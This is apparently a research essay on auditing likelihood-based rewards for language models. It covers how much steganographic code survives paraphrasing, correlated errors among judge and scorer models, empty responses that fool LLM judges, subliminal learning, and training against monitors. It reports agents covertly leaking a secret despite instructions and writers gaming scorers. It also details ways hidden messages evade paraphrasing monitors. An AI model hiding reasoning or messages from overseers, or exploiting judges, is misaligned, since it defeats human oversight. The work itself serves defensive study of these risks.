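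The false-start system might work through its few true parts. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to make everything up. That word matters a lot, since an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of the explanations, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims might also be a code, varying with the passage in a way the scorer has learned to decode.

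A second reader could help decide between these possibilities. If the scorer from the ordinary run reads the false-start explanations and does nearly as well, the information is probably in the true parts and the general subject. If it does much worse on them than on equally unfamiliar honest text, the false claims probably contain a private convention. Paraphrasing alone couldn't settle the question, because a faithful paraphraser would keep the false claims in both cases.

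A better reconstruction score also doesn't reliably indicate a more truthful system. Zhang and Turner point out that Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either of theirs, but was more truthful. Its claims about themes were plausible 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about particular people or things and 24% for claims about details.

#### Checking claims outside the text

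The score is even less reliable if someone chooses false claims to exploit it. Dingeto replaced true words with false ones in the explanations for a version of Pythia-160M retrained with RECAP. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but the false word chosen to keep the score highest lowered it by only 0.022, about 87% less.

Probes that read the activation directly did much better. They ranked a true word above a false one about 95% of the time, even when Dingeto had chosen the false word to maximize the reconstruction score. A probe did no better than chance on the ordinary version of the model, where the facts were harder to read from the activation. The protection was also limited to the words that RECAP had trained the model to keep readable.

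Readers can check claims about the input against the passage, but claims about what a model is planning need another kind of evidence. In the couplet example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation from "rabbit" to "mouse", changing related words to match. They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. This is better evidence that the activation influenced the rhyme than the reconstruction score was, because it tests the model's behavior.

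Explanations with many errors can still be useful as leads. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a test in which an AI auditor tried to find the motive researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. Anthropic advises reading the explanations for their themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

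More training may not make the explanations better leads. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tracked performance on several auditing tasks, such as detecting that a hint had misled a model. Every measure improved early in training, but some later got worse. Developers who want useful explanations should therefore decide when to stop training by testing what the text reveals about the model rather than waiting for the reconstruction score to level off.

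## How much planted information survives a paraphrase

The explanations that Anthropic and Dingeto paraphrased lost little of their score, so either the wording contained no code or the paraphrasers left a code largely intact. Telling which requires running the same paraphraser on text with a deliberately hidden message and measuring how much of the message survives.

The correction used for the invented football report shows why this matters. It assumed that paraphrasing removes a hidden code completely. If honest content keeps a share r of its lift and the code keeps a share s, the correction becomes

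hidden part = (r × original lift − lift after paraphrase) / (r − s).

In that example, paraphrasing reduced the mixed text's lift from 0.30 to 0.19 nats per token, and r was 0.90. If s is zero, the hidden part is 0.09 nats per token. If half the code survives (s = 0.5), the hidden part is 0.20, or two thirds of the original lift. If s equals r, the denominator is zero and the check can't measure the hidden part. Text from an unrewarded writer gives an estimate of r, and text with a planted message gives an estimate of s.

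### Planting a random message

Roger and Greenblatt introduced this kind of test in 2023. A program answers a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer, a separate model paraphrases the answer, and a decoder that knows the code tries to recover the string. Nobody could guess a random string from the question, so anything the decoder recovers beyond chance must have survived the paraphrase.

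Roger and Greenblatt built six hiding schemes, two from watermarking methods and four from instructions to a model. The schemes could call language models many times and use a code agreed in advance, which a model in training could not easily do. They made the schemes strong on purpose, so that the amount of information surviving a paraphrase would be a cautious upper estimate for real models. They also had GPT-4 judge the answers, because training would probably eliminate a code that made answers worse.

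Let n be the number of bits in the message and f the share of messages that the decoder recovers perfectly. The effective capacity, in bits per message, is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)].

A random message starts with n bits of uncertainty, and the other two terms are the uncertainty that remains after decoding. The formula treats all 2ⁿ − 1 wrong messages as equally likely. Perfect decoding gives a capacity of n, and pure guessing gives zero.

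For long messages, the capacity is roughly f × n, where f is the fraction of answers from which the decoder recovers the message and n is the message's length in bits. If the decoder recovers a 30-bit message from 5% of answers and gets nothing from the rest, the capacity is 1.2 bits per answer, compared with the rough estimate of 1.5. Some answers can therefore carry a complete message even when the average is low.

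Paraphrasing brought almost every scheme below 2 bits per answer. Answers were typically 750 to 1,300 characters long, and Roger and Greenblatt summarize the result as at most 3 bits per kilobyte (about 1,000 characters of English). They estimated capacity in two other ways and got similar results.

The paraphraser's instructions considerably affected how many hidden messages survived. In one version, GPT-3.5 had to keep all the information in the answer. In the other, it also received the question and had to keep only what was relevant. The second version removed more of the hidden messages because GPT-3.5 could drop pointless details. Honest answers lost at most about 8% of their quality.

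Some messages survived because the paraphraser did not detect them. Suppose the decoder and the paraphraser each independently detect an n-bit message in a share q of answers. The message gets through only when the decoder detects it and the paraphraser does not, so an average of nq(1 − q) bits per answer survives. For a 30-bit message, this is 7.5 bits when q is 0.5 and still 2.7 bits when q is 0.9.

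Roger and Greenblatt therefore added a judge that penalized suspicious answers. It caught the most blatant scheme, but a version of that scheme adapted to the judge still passed an average of 2 bits per answer through the paraphraser without a penalty. The limit of 3 bits per kilobyte is best read as specific to these schemes and this paraphraser.

### A code with eight symbols

In a later experiment, much more planted information survived the paraphrase. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) mainly proves a theorem about how a hidden message lengthens the shortest possible description of a text, but it also tests a code that uses one of eight symbols per sentence and can therefore carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits per sentence.

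Shportko used 300 texts of one to six sentences. The decoder identified 95.7% of the symbols in the original texts and 54.8% after an adversarial paraphrase, while guessing would have identified 12.5%. With these figures, the capacity formula gives the following results in bits per sentence.

| | Before paraphrase | After paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty at the start | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Remaining uncertainty about whether the symbol is right | 0.26 | 0.99 |
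| Remaining uncertainty about which symbol it is, if wrong | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Capacity | 2.62 | 0.74 |

The paraphrase left 28% of the information. Comparing the accuracies would have suggested that 57% survived, because accuracy gives credit for lucky guesses.

Shportko reports about 39 bits per kilobyte before paraphrasing and 14 after, which would mean 36% survived. The per-sentence figures, 2.62 bits before and 0.74 after, give 28%. Mixed units may explain the difference. The paper defines n as the number of bits attempted per kilobyte but f as the accuracy per sentence, and the formula works only if both use the same unit. If 2.62 bits per sentence corresponds to 39 bits per kilobyte, a kilobyte holds about 15 sentences, and 0.74 bits per sentence comes to 11 bits per kilobyte. The published 14 would be right if paraphrasing had shortened the average sentence from 67 characters to 53.

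The per-sentence figures are also lower bounds, because the formula assumes errors are spread evenly over the wrong symbols, and that pattern preserves the least information. Suppose a paraphraser left four of the eight symbols intact and changed the other four to the same one of those. Accuracy would be 50% and the formula would give 0.60 bits, but the decoded symbols would carry 1.55 bits. In Shportko's results, the errors after paraphrasing leaned heavily towards one symbol, so the surviving information was probably above 0.74 bits.

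Models from a single family did the hiding, paraphrasing and decoding. With models from other companies, the paraphraser might remove more and the decoder might recover less. Even so, the amount that survived paraphrasing is several times Roger and Greenblatt's limit, so their figure can't be assumed to hold for a new paraphraser or a new kind of code.

### What a few bits are worth

Capacity in bits converts to log-likelihood at 0.693 nats per bit. If a text carries only a code, and the scorer's prediction without the text is well calibrated, the average total lift cannot exceed the information the code delivers.

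If a scorer has no idea which of four options is correct, the 2 bits needed to identify the right one are worth 1.39 nats of lift. A paraphrased sentence that retains 0.74 bits of planted information could supply up to 0.51 nats, or 37% of the maximum, which would raise the geometric mean probability of the right answer from 25% to about 42%. Three such sentences could carry 2.2 bits, enough in principle to identify the option, although a reliable code would need more text to correct errors.

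Roger and Greenblatt conclude that 3 bits per kilobyte would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. This is plausible for a long hidden plan, but far fewer bits are enough to raise the likelihood of a one-letter answer. Viteri and colleagues let Llama write between 50 and 150 tokens on their question-answering tests, which is very roughly 200 to 600 characters. A text of that length can carry 0.6 to 1.8 bits at 3 bits per kilobyte, or 2.8 to 8.4 bits at 14 bits per kilobyte.

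The information that survives a paraphrase adds less per token when the target is longer. Over a 40-token equation ending, 0.51 nats is 0.013 nats per token, compared with about 0.2 for the best forecasts in Ranard's benchmark. The same code could therefore provide a large part of the reward in one task and almost none in another.

Coded information that survives paraphrasing does more harm when a developer uses paraphrasing to remove codes than when they use it to detect them. If a code supplied the full 1.39 nats and 0.51 remained after paraphrasing, the 63% fall would be hard to miss, but a developer who relied on paraphrasing to remove the code might wrongly assume that the remaining 0.51 nats did not come from it.

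### Guessing the surviving share

Researchers have also used paraphrasing to test the reasoning of deployed models, where nobody knows whether the text contains a code. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Fabien Roger (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roger then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the originals had relied on a code in their wording, the copy trained on the paraphrases should have learned less.

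The two copies solved almost the same share of problems. Training on empty reasoning, or on counting from 1 to 3,000 before the answer, worked poorly, so the content of the reasoning mattered. Anthropic later ran a similar test on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Accuracy was again nearly identical, at about 86%, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of the model's system card.

How to interpret such a result depends on s. In a discussion of the experiment, Roger said it was unclear how much of a code the paraphrases would remove, but guessed at least 20%. If so, the correction formula with r = 1 and s = 0.8 implies that coded reasoning could account for at most about five times the gap between the two copies, or 7 percentage points. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points, so Roger did not find a possible 7 points very worrying.

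This argument is mostly sound, though accuracy need not fall in proportion to the share of a code that the paraphraser removes. But the factor of five is an estimate made by looking at paraphrases and judging how much they had changed. If the paraphraser removed only 2% of a code, the factor would be 50, and the same small gap would be compatible with mostly coded reasoning.

### Lighter and heavier paraphrasers

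Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues replaced this guess with a measurement in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to summarize loan applications while conveying the applicant's nationality through a planted code, and to accept or reject applications from the summaries alone. In this artificial task, nationality determined the correct decision, but a reader using only the financial details could still be right about 70% of the time.

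The researchers tested six simple codes and two paraphrasing prompts. The lighter prompt was adapted from Roger's, and the heavier one instructed the model to disrupt every possible hiding place while keeping the meaning. Before paraphrasing, the decisions were 100% accurate with every code. The table shows the accuracy afterwards.

| Location of the code | After light paraphrase | After heavy paraphrase |
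|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first code | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second code | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first code | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second code | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first code | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second code | 100% | 100% |

The light paraphraser fully disrupted only one of the six codes. It left one of the formatting codes intact, even though a simple program that standardized the layout could have erased it. For that code, s is 1 and Roger's bound no longer exists.

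The heavy paraphraser was much better at removing information planted in formatting and wording, but it also damaged the content. A model compared samples of the summaries with their paraphrases and judged that the light version preserved the content in 97% of cases and the heavy version in 84%. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses, and in another, 12 years became "a decade and a half".

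To see whether this damage mattered, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code. Heavy paraphrasing lowered the overall accuracy of decisions only from 69% to 66%. But accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applications that deserved acceptance and fell from 67% to 59% on those that deserved rejection, because vague language had removed some of the unfavorable information. A developer who saw only the applications that deserved rejection might well conclude that paraphrasing had destroyed a code.

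A likelihood scorer would probably be stricter than this accept-or-reject test. Even harmless rewording can reduce a formula's lift by about a quarter, and a wrong number reduces it more. For each paraphraser, the calibration therefore needs clean text to measure the damage and planted text to measure the removal. A heavier prompt is an improvement only if it lowers s by more than it lowers r.

### When the decoder can adapt

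The loan experiment probably understates how much information survived the heavy paraphraser. With one of the wording codes, the decoder's accuracy fell to 38%, well below the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way decision. Reversing the decoder's answers would have made them right 62% of the time. The paraphraser had reversed part of the code rather than erasing it, and the decoder could not adjust because it had learned only from original summaries.

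More generally, a paraphraser preserves the distinction between two expressions if it always replaces each with a different fixed substitute. A reader trained on paraphrased text can learn the substitutes. To erase the distinction, the paraphraser has to replace both expressions with the same one or choose between the substitutes at random. Roger hoped that sampling the paraphrases with some randomness would do this, but conceded that it was unclear how far it did.

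Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) show in *Despite Instructions* how much adaptation can matter. They paired agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent knew a secret with four possible values and had instructions to keep it confidential, while the other tried to infer it from the first agent's routine messages. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the agents could learn from a record of earlier rounds, including whether each guess was right.

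After 60 rounds, the receiving agents were right 98.8% of the time. Paraphrasing the messages at that point cut their accuracy to 45%, compared with 25% for guessing. Factual errors in the paraphrases don't explain the whole drop, because correct answers also fell from 28 to 12 on the 28 paraphrases that the researchers judged faithful.

In three new pairs, the paraphraser rewrote every message from the first round. These pairs learned more slowly and finished with accuracies of 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, while three matched pairs without a paraphraser all reached 100%. The capacity formula with n = 2 puts these results on a common scale.

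| Condition | Accuracy | Bits per message |
|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase, ten pairs | 98.8% | 1.89 |
| Paraphrase after learning, same ten pairs | 45% | 0.14 |
| Paraphrase throughout, weakest of three pairs | 75% | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase throughout, two stronger pairs | 87.5% | 1.26 |

A test on the established code would have suggested that 7% of the information survives a paraphrase, but the pairs that learned through the paraphraser transmitted 40% to 63% of the possible 2 bits. Three pairs are a small sample, and some paraphrases changed facts in ways the agents might have used. Still, it makes sense that more information survived for these pairs, because the agents kept whatever distinctions the paraphraser preserved.

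A value of s therefore applies only to codes that developed without the paraphraser. If the scorer reads paraphrased text during training, the calibration should at least train the decoder on paraphrases to the same extent. Otherwise the measured residue will be too low.

### Codes in the meaning

The last two rows of the loan table show a limit that better prompts cannot remove. The heavy paraphraser replaced 68% and 83% of the pairs of neighboring words in those summaries, but decisions were still 95% and 100% accurate. Because the message is part of the meaning, a perfectly faithful paraphrase would give r = s = 1 and make the correction formula's denominator zero.

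Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that signals in the meaning of a model's reasoning survived paraphrasing better than keyword signals in every model and dataset they tested. Paraphrasing that targets specific codes can remove more, but it requires some idea of what the writer might be hiding.

Roger and Greenblatt suggest limiting the writer's choices instead. An evaluator could penalize an obscure example where a standard one exists, or an unusual prime number where a common cryptographic library already supplies one. This leaves less room for a hidden message, but it also penalizes honest writers who have a good reason for an unusual choice. It works only where standard choices exist, and a forecast or a plan for a novel has few of them.

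The loan summaries may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they allow more choice about what to mention and how to present it than a mathematical derivation does. Anwar and colleagues also taught the codes directly through clean examples, and a code that emerged from a reward might be noisier and easier to disrupt. However, they point out that in earlier reinforcement learning experiments with the same loan task, a model learned a code based on meaning without any examples to copy.

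How easily a likelihood reward produces such a code probably depends on what information the writer already has. Schulz and colleagues found that when models did learn through supervised training to hide a computation in ordinary-looking text, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they needed to learn to pass a hidden message. A writer that describes an activation, or that has computed a multiple-choice answer before it starts to write, only needs to be able to pass a message. Llama would need to be able to hide a computation in order to conceal the running totals for a sum of fifteen numbers.

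## Errors and weaknesses that different scorers share

A code in the meaning of a text can survive even a heavy paraphrase, so the main way to catch it is with a held-out scorer. How well that works depends on how similar language models' mistakes are. Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from models that answer questions or judge answers, so applying it to likelihood scores takes some inference.

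### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. To exclude this agreement, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the models picked the same wrong option. They used published answers from two leaderboards, HuggingFace (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions).

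Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrong would pick the same option 33% of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, random choice would produce 13% agreement, and the actual average was 42%.

Some of this agreement would arise even between models with nothing in common, because one wrong option is often more attractive than the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often an attractive one. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The cause of the agreement hardly matters for a held-out check, because a wrong answer that attracts every model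 is a shared bias wherever it came from.

Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models agree more when both are wrong. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 8. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while accuracy had a much larger effect. They estimated that two models of average accuracy from different developers would agree on about 60% of their joint errors, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate would agree on about 74%. Good scorers are therefore likely to have more errors in common than poor ones.

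### Agreement in probabilities

Counting chosen options ignores how sure a model was, and a likelihood score depends on exactly that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure from the probabilities themselves:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

c_obs is the average chance, over all questions, that two models give the same answer when each answer is drawn at random from that model's probabilities. c_exp is the same chance for two unrelated models that put as much probability on the correct answers as these two do. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies.

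For example, suppose two models each give the correct one of four options an average probability of 0.60. Unrelated models would agree on the correct answer 36% of the time and on one of the three wrong answers another 5.3% of the time, so c_exp is 0.413. If the observed agreement is 0.53, κ is 0.20.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. κ was higher among more capable models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

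They also found that judges favor models like themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer. After controlling for the answering model's accuracy, judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, as measured by κ, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which did better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

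These results do not directly measure likelihood lift, because two scorers could start from similar probabilities for a question, and an added text could then change those probabilities quite differently.

### How little a second agreement adds

A short calculation shows what correlated errors do to a held-out check. Suppose half the texts exploit some bias and half are sound. Each scorer passes every sound text and wrongly passes 10% of the exploitative ones. The chance that both scorers pass an exploitative text follows from a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of models:

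P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With both rates at 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

Exploitative texts make up 9.1% of those that pass the original scorer. The table gives their share among the texts that pass both scorers. The last column gives the number of independent scorers the pair is equivalent to, 2 / (1 + ρ).

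| Correlation of errors | Chance that the held-out scorer repeats an error | Exploitative share after both pass | Equivalent independent scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0% | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 32.5% | 3.1% | 1.60 |
| 0.39 | 45.1% | 4.3% | 1.44 |
| 0.65 | 68.5% | 6.4% | 1.21 |
| 1 | 100% | 9.1% | 1.00 |

When the scorers' errors are independent, the held-out scorer cuts the exploitative share to about a ninth. When the errors have a correlation of 0.39, it cuts the share roughly in half, and at 0.65, by less than a third.

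The value of ρ = 0.39 is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it as the average among nine judges from seven model families that decided whether one sentence followed from another. The number of independent votes from k judges is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which gives 2.18 for this panel. Adding more such judges can't raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have done so 99.99% of the time.

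Training a writer against the original scorer favors exploitative texts that this scorer passes, so almost all the protection has to come from the held-out scorer. If those texts resemble the original scorer's ordinary errors, and the two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the held-out scorer would pass 45% of them, compared with 10% if the errors were independent. But training might instead find quirks that no other model has, and then the held-out scorer would catch nearly all of the texts. Correlations measured on ordinary questions don't show which is more likely.

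### Other families make similar errors

Choosing a held-out scorer from another model family is an obvious way to lower the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues used 15 open models from five families to test how much this helps. They gave the models true and false claims and used probes to read each model's verdict from its activations.

With one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two of the families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made pairing models from different families look worse than it should. Excluding those two models removed the rise, but pairing across families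 still had no consistent benefit.

A lower correlation may help so little because, in the formula, the rate of shared errors also depends on each scorer's own error rate. Suppose the original scorer has an error rate of 10%. A related model with an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.36 would share its errors on 2.9% of the exploitative texts. An unrelated model with an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.26 would share them on 3.3%, so the related model would be the better check. In the study, the proportion of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. That range is far wider than the difference between families, so the particular pair one intends to use is worth testing.

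Studies of other tasks also found shared errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors had correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7. Errors were not distinguishably more alike among models from the same family than among the rest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

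### Empty answers that several judges accept

Some weaknesses are so common that the same trick works on many models. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came across one when a training run collapsed, as described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Qwen2.5-72B was judging whether each response matched a reference answer. The model being trained had stopped solving the problems and wrote only a few words of introduction, which the judge kept accepting.

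The researchers then tried ten empty responses, such as punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, on a range of judges and five sets of problems. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 81% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Three existing models fine-tuned for this kind of judging accepted 1% to 14%. Two that Zhao and colleagues trained on examples of empty responses accepted less than 1%. Newer general models may do better, but these results show that models from several companies can share the same weakness, though to very different degrees.

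The choice of second judge also matters. If a writer had learned this trick against Llama 3 70B, checking its responses with o1 would usually have exposed the trick, but Qwen2.5-72B would have missed it in most of them, even though that model comes from a different company.

A judge is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and it outputs yes or no. Because the reference answer is in its prompt, it can approve a response that contains no answer. A likelihood scorer, by contrast, has to predict the reference answer without having it in the prompt, so an empty phrase gives it no information about which answer is right.

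An empty phrase can still produce lift by shifting the scorer's probability toward the right answer format. Suppose the target is one of four letters, but the scorer gives 40% of its probability to other continuations. A phrase that moves all of this probability onto the letters, in proportion to their existing probabilities, makes the correct letter 1.67 times as probable, a lift of 0.51 nats. The frozen scorer in Viteri and colleagues' early experiments had this kind of uncertainty about what would follow "Answer:". The same phrase would produce lift with any held-out scorer that had the same uncertainty. This is an inference, since Zhao and colleagues tested verdicts, but scoring a few fixed phrases with both models would be an easy way to check it.

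### Copying and common training text

Likelihood scorers probably share two further weaknesses. The argument here rests on how language models work, not on an experiment with rewarded text.

One weakness that different scorers share is a tendency to copy from the prompt, and Ranard's two-equation layout relies on this tendency. A writer could exploit it by filling a plan for a novel's next chapter with every character's name, without predicting anything that happens.

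Suppose names make up 5% of the chapter's tokens and the list of names doubles the probability of each one. The gain is 0.69 nats on each of those tokens, or 0.035 nats per token over the chapter, ignoring any loss on other words. In VR-CLI, a gain of 0.02 was enough for the full reward. The gain would be smaller if the scorer's prompt already contained the names. A held-out scorer that also copies names from the list would reward it too.

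The control in the VR-CLI follow-up subtracts the plan's lift on a chapter from a different book. It would miss this because the names don't occur in the other book, so there would be little lift to subtract. A chapter from elsewhere in the same novel would be a better control.

The other likely weakness comes from shared training text. Developers train on many of the same books and web pages, so two unrelated scorers may both have memorized parts of a target. A writer could then name the book and chapter, and those few words might raise the probability of hundreds of tokens under both scorers without telling a reader what the chapter says. A third scorer trained on the same book wouldn't reveal the problem. Targets published after both scorers' training data ends would avoid it, so Ranard's use of recent papers probably helps.

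### Signals that stay within one base model

Subliminal learning is the opposite case, a signal that one model can pick up and most others can't. Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls, then trained a student, another copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. The effect mostly did not appear when teacher and student had different base models.

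Later work found some transfer between different models, but much less. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences, and researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student named the cat as its favorite animal in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

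In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the things two models can have in common. They used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The gains in the table are increases in the probability of the target animal and include only students that beat every control.

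| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

In these Pythia models, the initial weights mattered more than the order of the training data. Once the initial weights differed, using a model from another family did not clearly reduce the effect further. A few pairs of unrelated models still showed large effects, with gains of up to 61 points, so different initial weights do not guarantee a small effect.

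Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, ran a test closer to likelihood scoring. They extracted the direction in a model's activations that corresponded to a trait, such as loving cats, added it to those activations, and measured how well the model predicted text written under the influence of that trait.

Adding the direction made a model better at predicting its own text. OLMo's direction made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers and had no effect on how well it predicted Qwen's ordinary prose. But between two versions of OLMo, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason, adding the direction improved predictions in every combination. So a model's text can have a statistical trace that closely related models detect but an unrelated model doesn't.

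If a hidden channel depends on peculiarities of the base model, another version of that model may still respond to it, which is a good reason to take the held-out scorer from another model family. The evidence for this is indirect, because subliminal learning works by training the student, and Blank and colleagues changed the model's activations, while a held-out scorer only processes the text. Most rewarded text is also prose, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which hidden influence through natural language did cross model families. The failures to transfer through numbers may therefore make private signals look easier to block than they are.

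### Choosing a held-out scorer

Using models from different families, as Ranard did with Qwen3-8B and Kimi K2.6, therefore protects better against a private code than against a tendency the models share, such as copying.

Models from different companies may be the same underneath. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A developer choosing a held-out scorer should compare the candidates' behavior as well as their origins.

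Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to estimate which models are likely to share errors without using answer keys. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the responses in pairs. Two responses have patterns in common when they take up less space compressed together than their separate compressed sizes would suggest. After a correction for length and the mix of characters, models with fewer common patterns also gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated tests. The correlation between this difference in patterns and shared errors was modest, averaging −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Differences in meaning alone didn't predict fewer shared errors. The measure could help narrow a list of candidate scorers, but it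 can't show that any of them is independent.

A much weaker scorer may share fewer errors with the original, but it may respond mainly to a stated answer, as GPT-2 did in Viteri and colleagues' test. A scorer of similar ability from another developer is usually the better choice, provided that ordinary text keeps most of its lift under the new scorer.

Adding more scorers has limits that researchers had already found with reward models, which learn to predict human preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined several reward models to make them harder to exploit. Groups whose members were pretrained separately did better than groups whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. Neither kind of group eliminated exploitation, because all the members of a group made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language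 Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. As a group grows, independent errors average out, but training still converges on any bias its members share.

How much a third scorer adds also depends on the task. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models failed on the same 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics test. On a graduate-level science test, each of the 130 questions examined was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. Pairwise correlations can't reveal this difference, because they don't determine how often a whole group fails together. To measure that, a developer would have to give all the candidate scorers the same deliberately useless texts and count how many get a high lift from every scorer.

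## Putting the checks inside the reward

A developer with a good paraphraser and a good second model could also use them during training. If the scorer reads only paraphrased text, a code in the wording earns little reward. Requiring that a second model also be able to use the text reduces the reward for conventions that only the first scorer can use. Either change might lead to plainer text. But training then favors whatever gets past the check, so the same paraphraser or second model can no longer serve as an independent test.

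### What a pass means after training against the check

Matt MacDermott gives a numerical example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. A developer has many ideas for training an AI that shares the developer's aims, and 10% of them work. A test passes 90% of the good models and 10% of the bad ones. If the developer applies the test only at the end and discards the failures, 9 good models and 9 bad ones pass out of every 100, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer instead penalizes failure during training, and a tiny change is enough to get a bad model through, almost every model passes, and the chance that a passing model is good stays near 10%.

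The second result depends on how easy the test is to get around. A writer whose code fails against a paraphraser might learn a code that survives paraphrasing, or it might learn to state the same information plainly, which would mean the training has worked. Passing that paraphraser's test can't distinguish the two outcomes.

Repeated testing also weakens a check, though less than training does. If every trained writer develops a code but still has a 10% chance of passing the check, a developer who tests ten writers has a 65% chance of seeing at least one pass. This calculation assumes the results are independent, and one reader objected that different training ideas probably succeed or fail together.

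Holding back every check is also a problem, because training needs some measure of good behavior. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore recommends using some measures in training and keeping others for evaluation. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, also argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful when held back.

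Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far a model adapts to the judge that rewards it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini judged which criteria on a list each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers by the same criteria but did not influence training.

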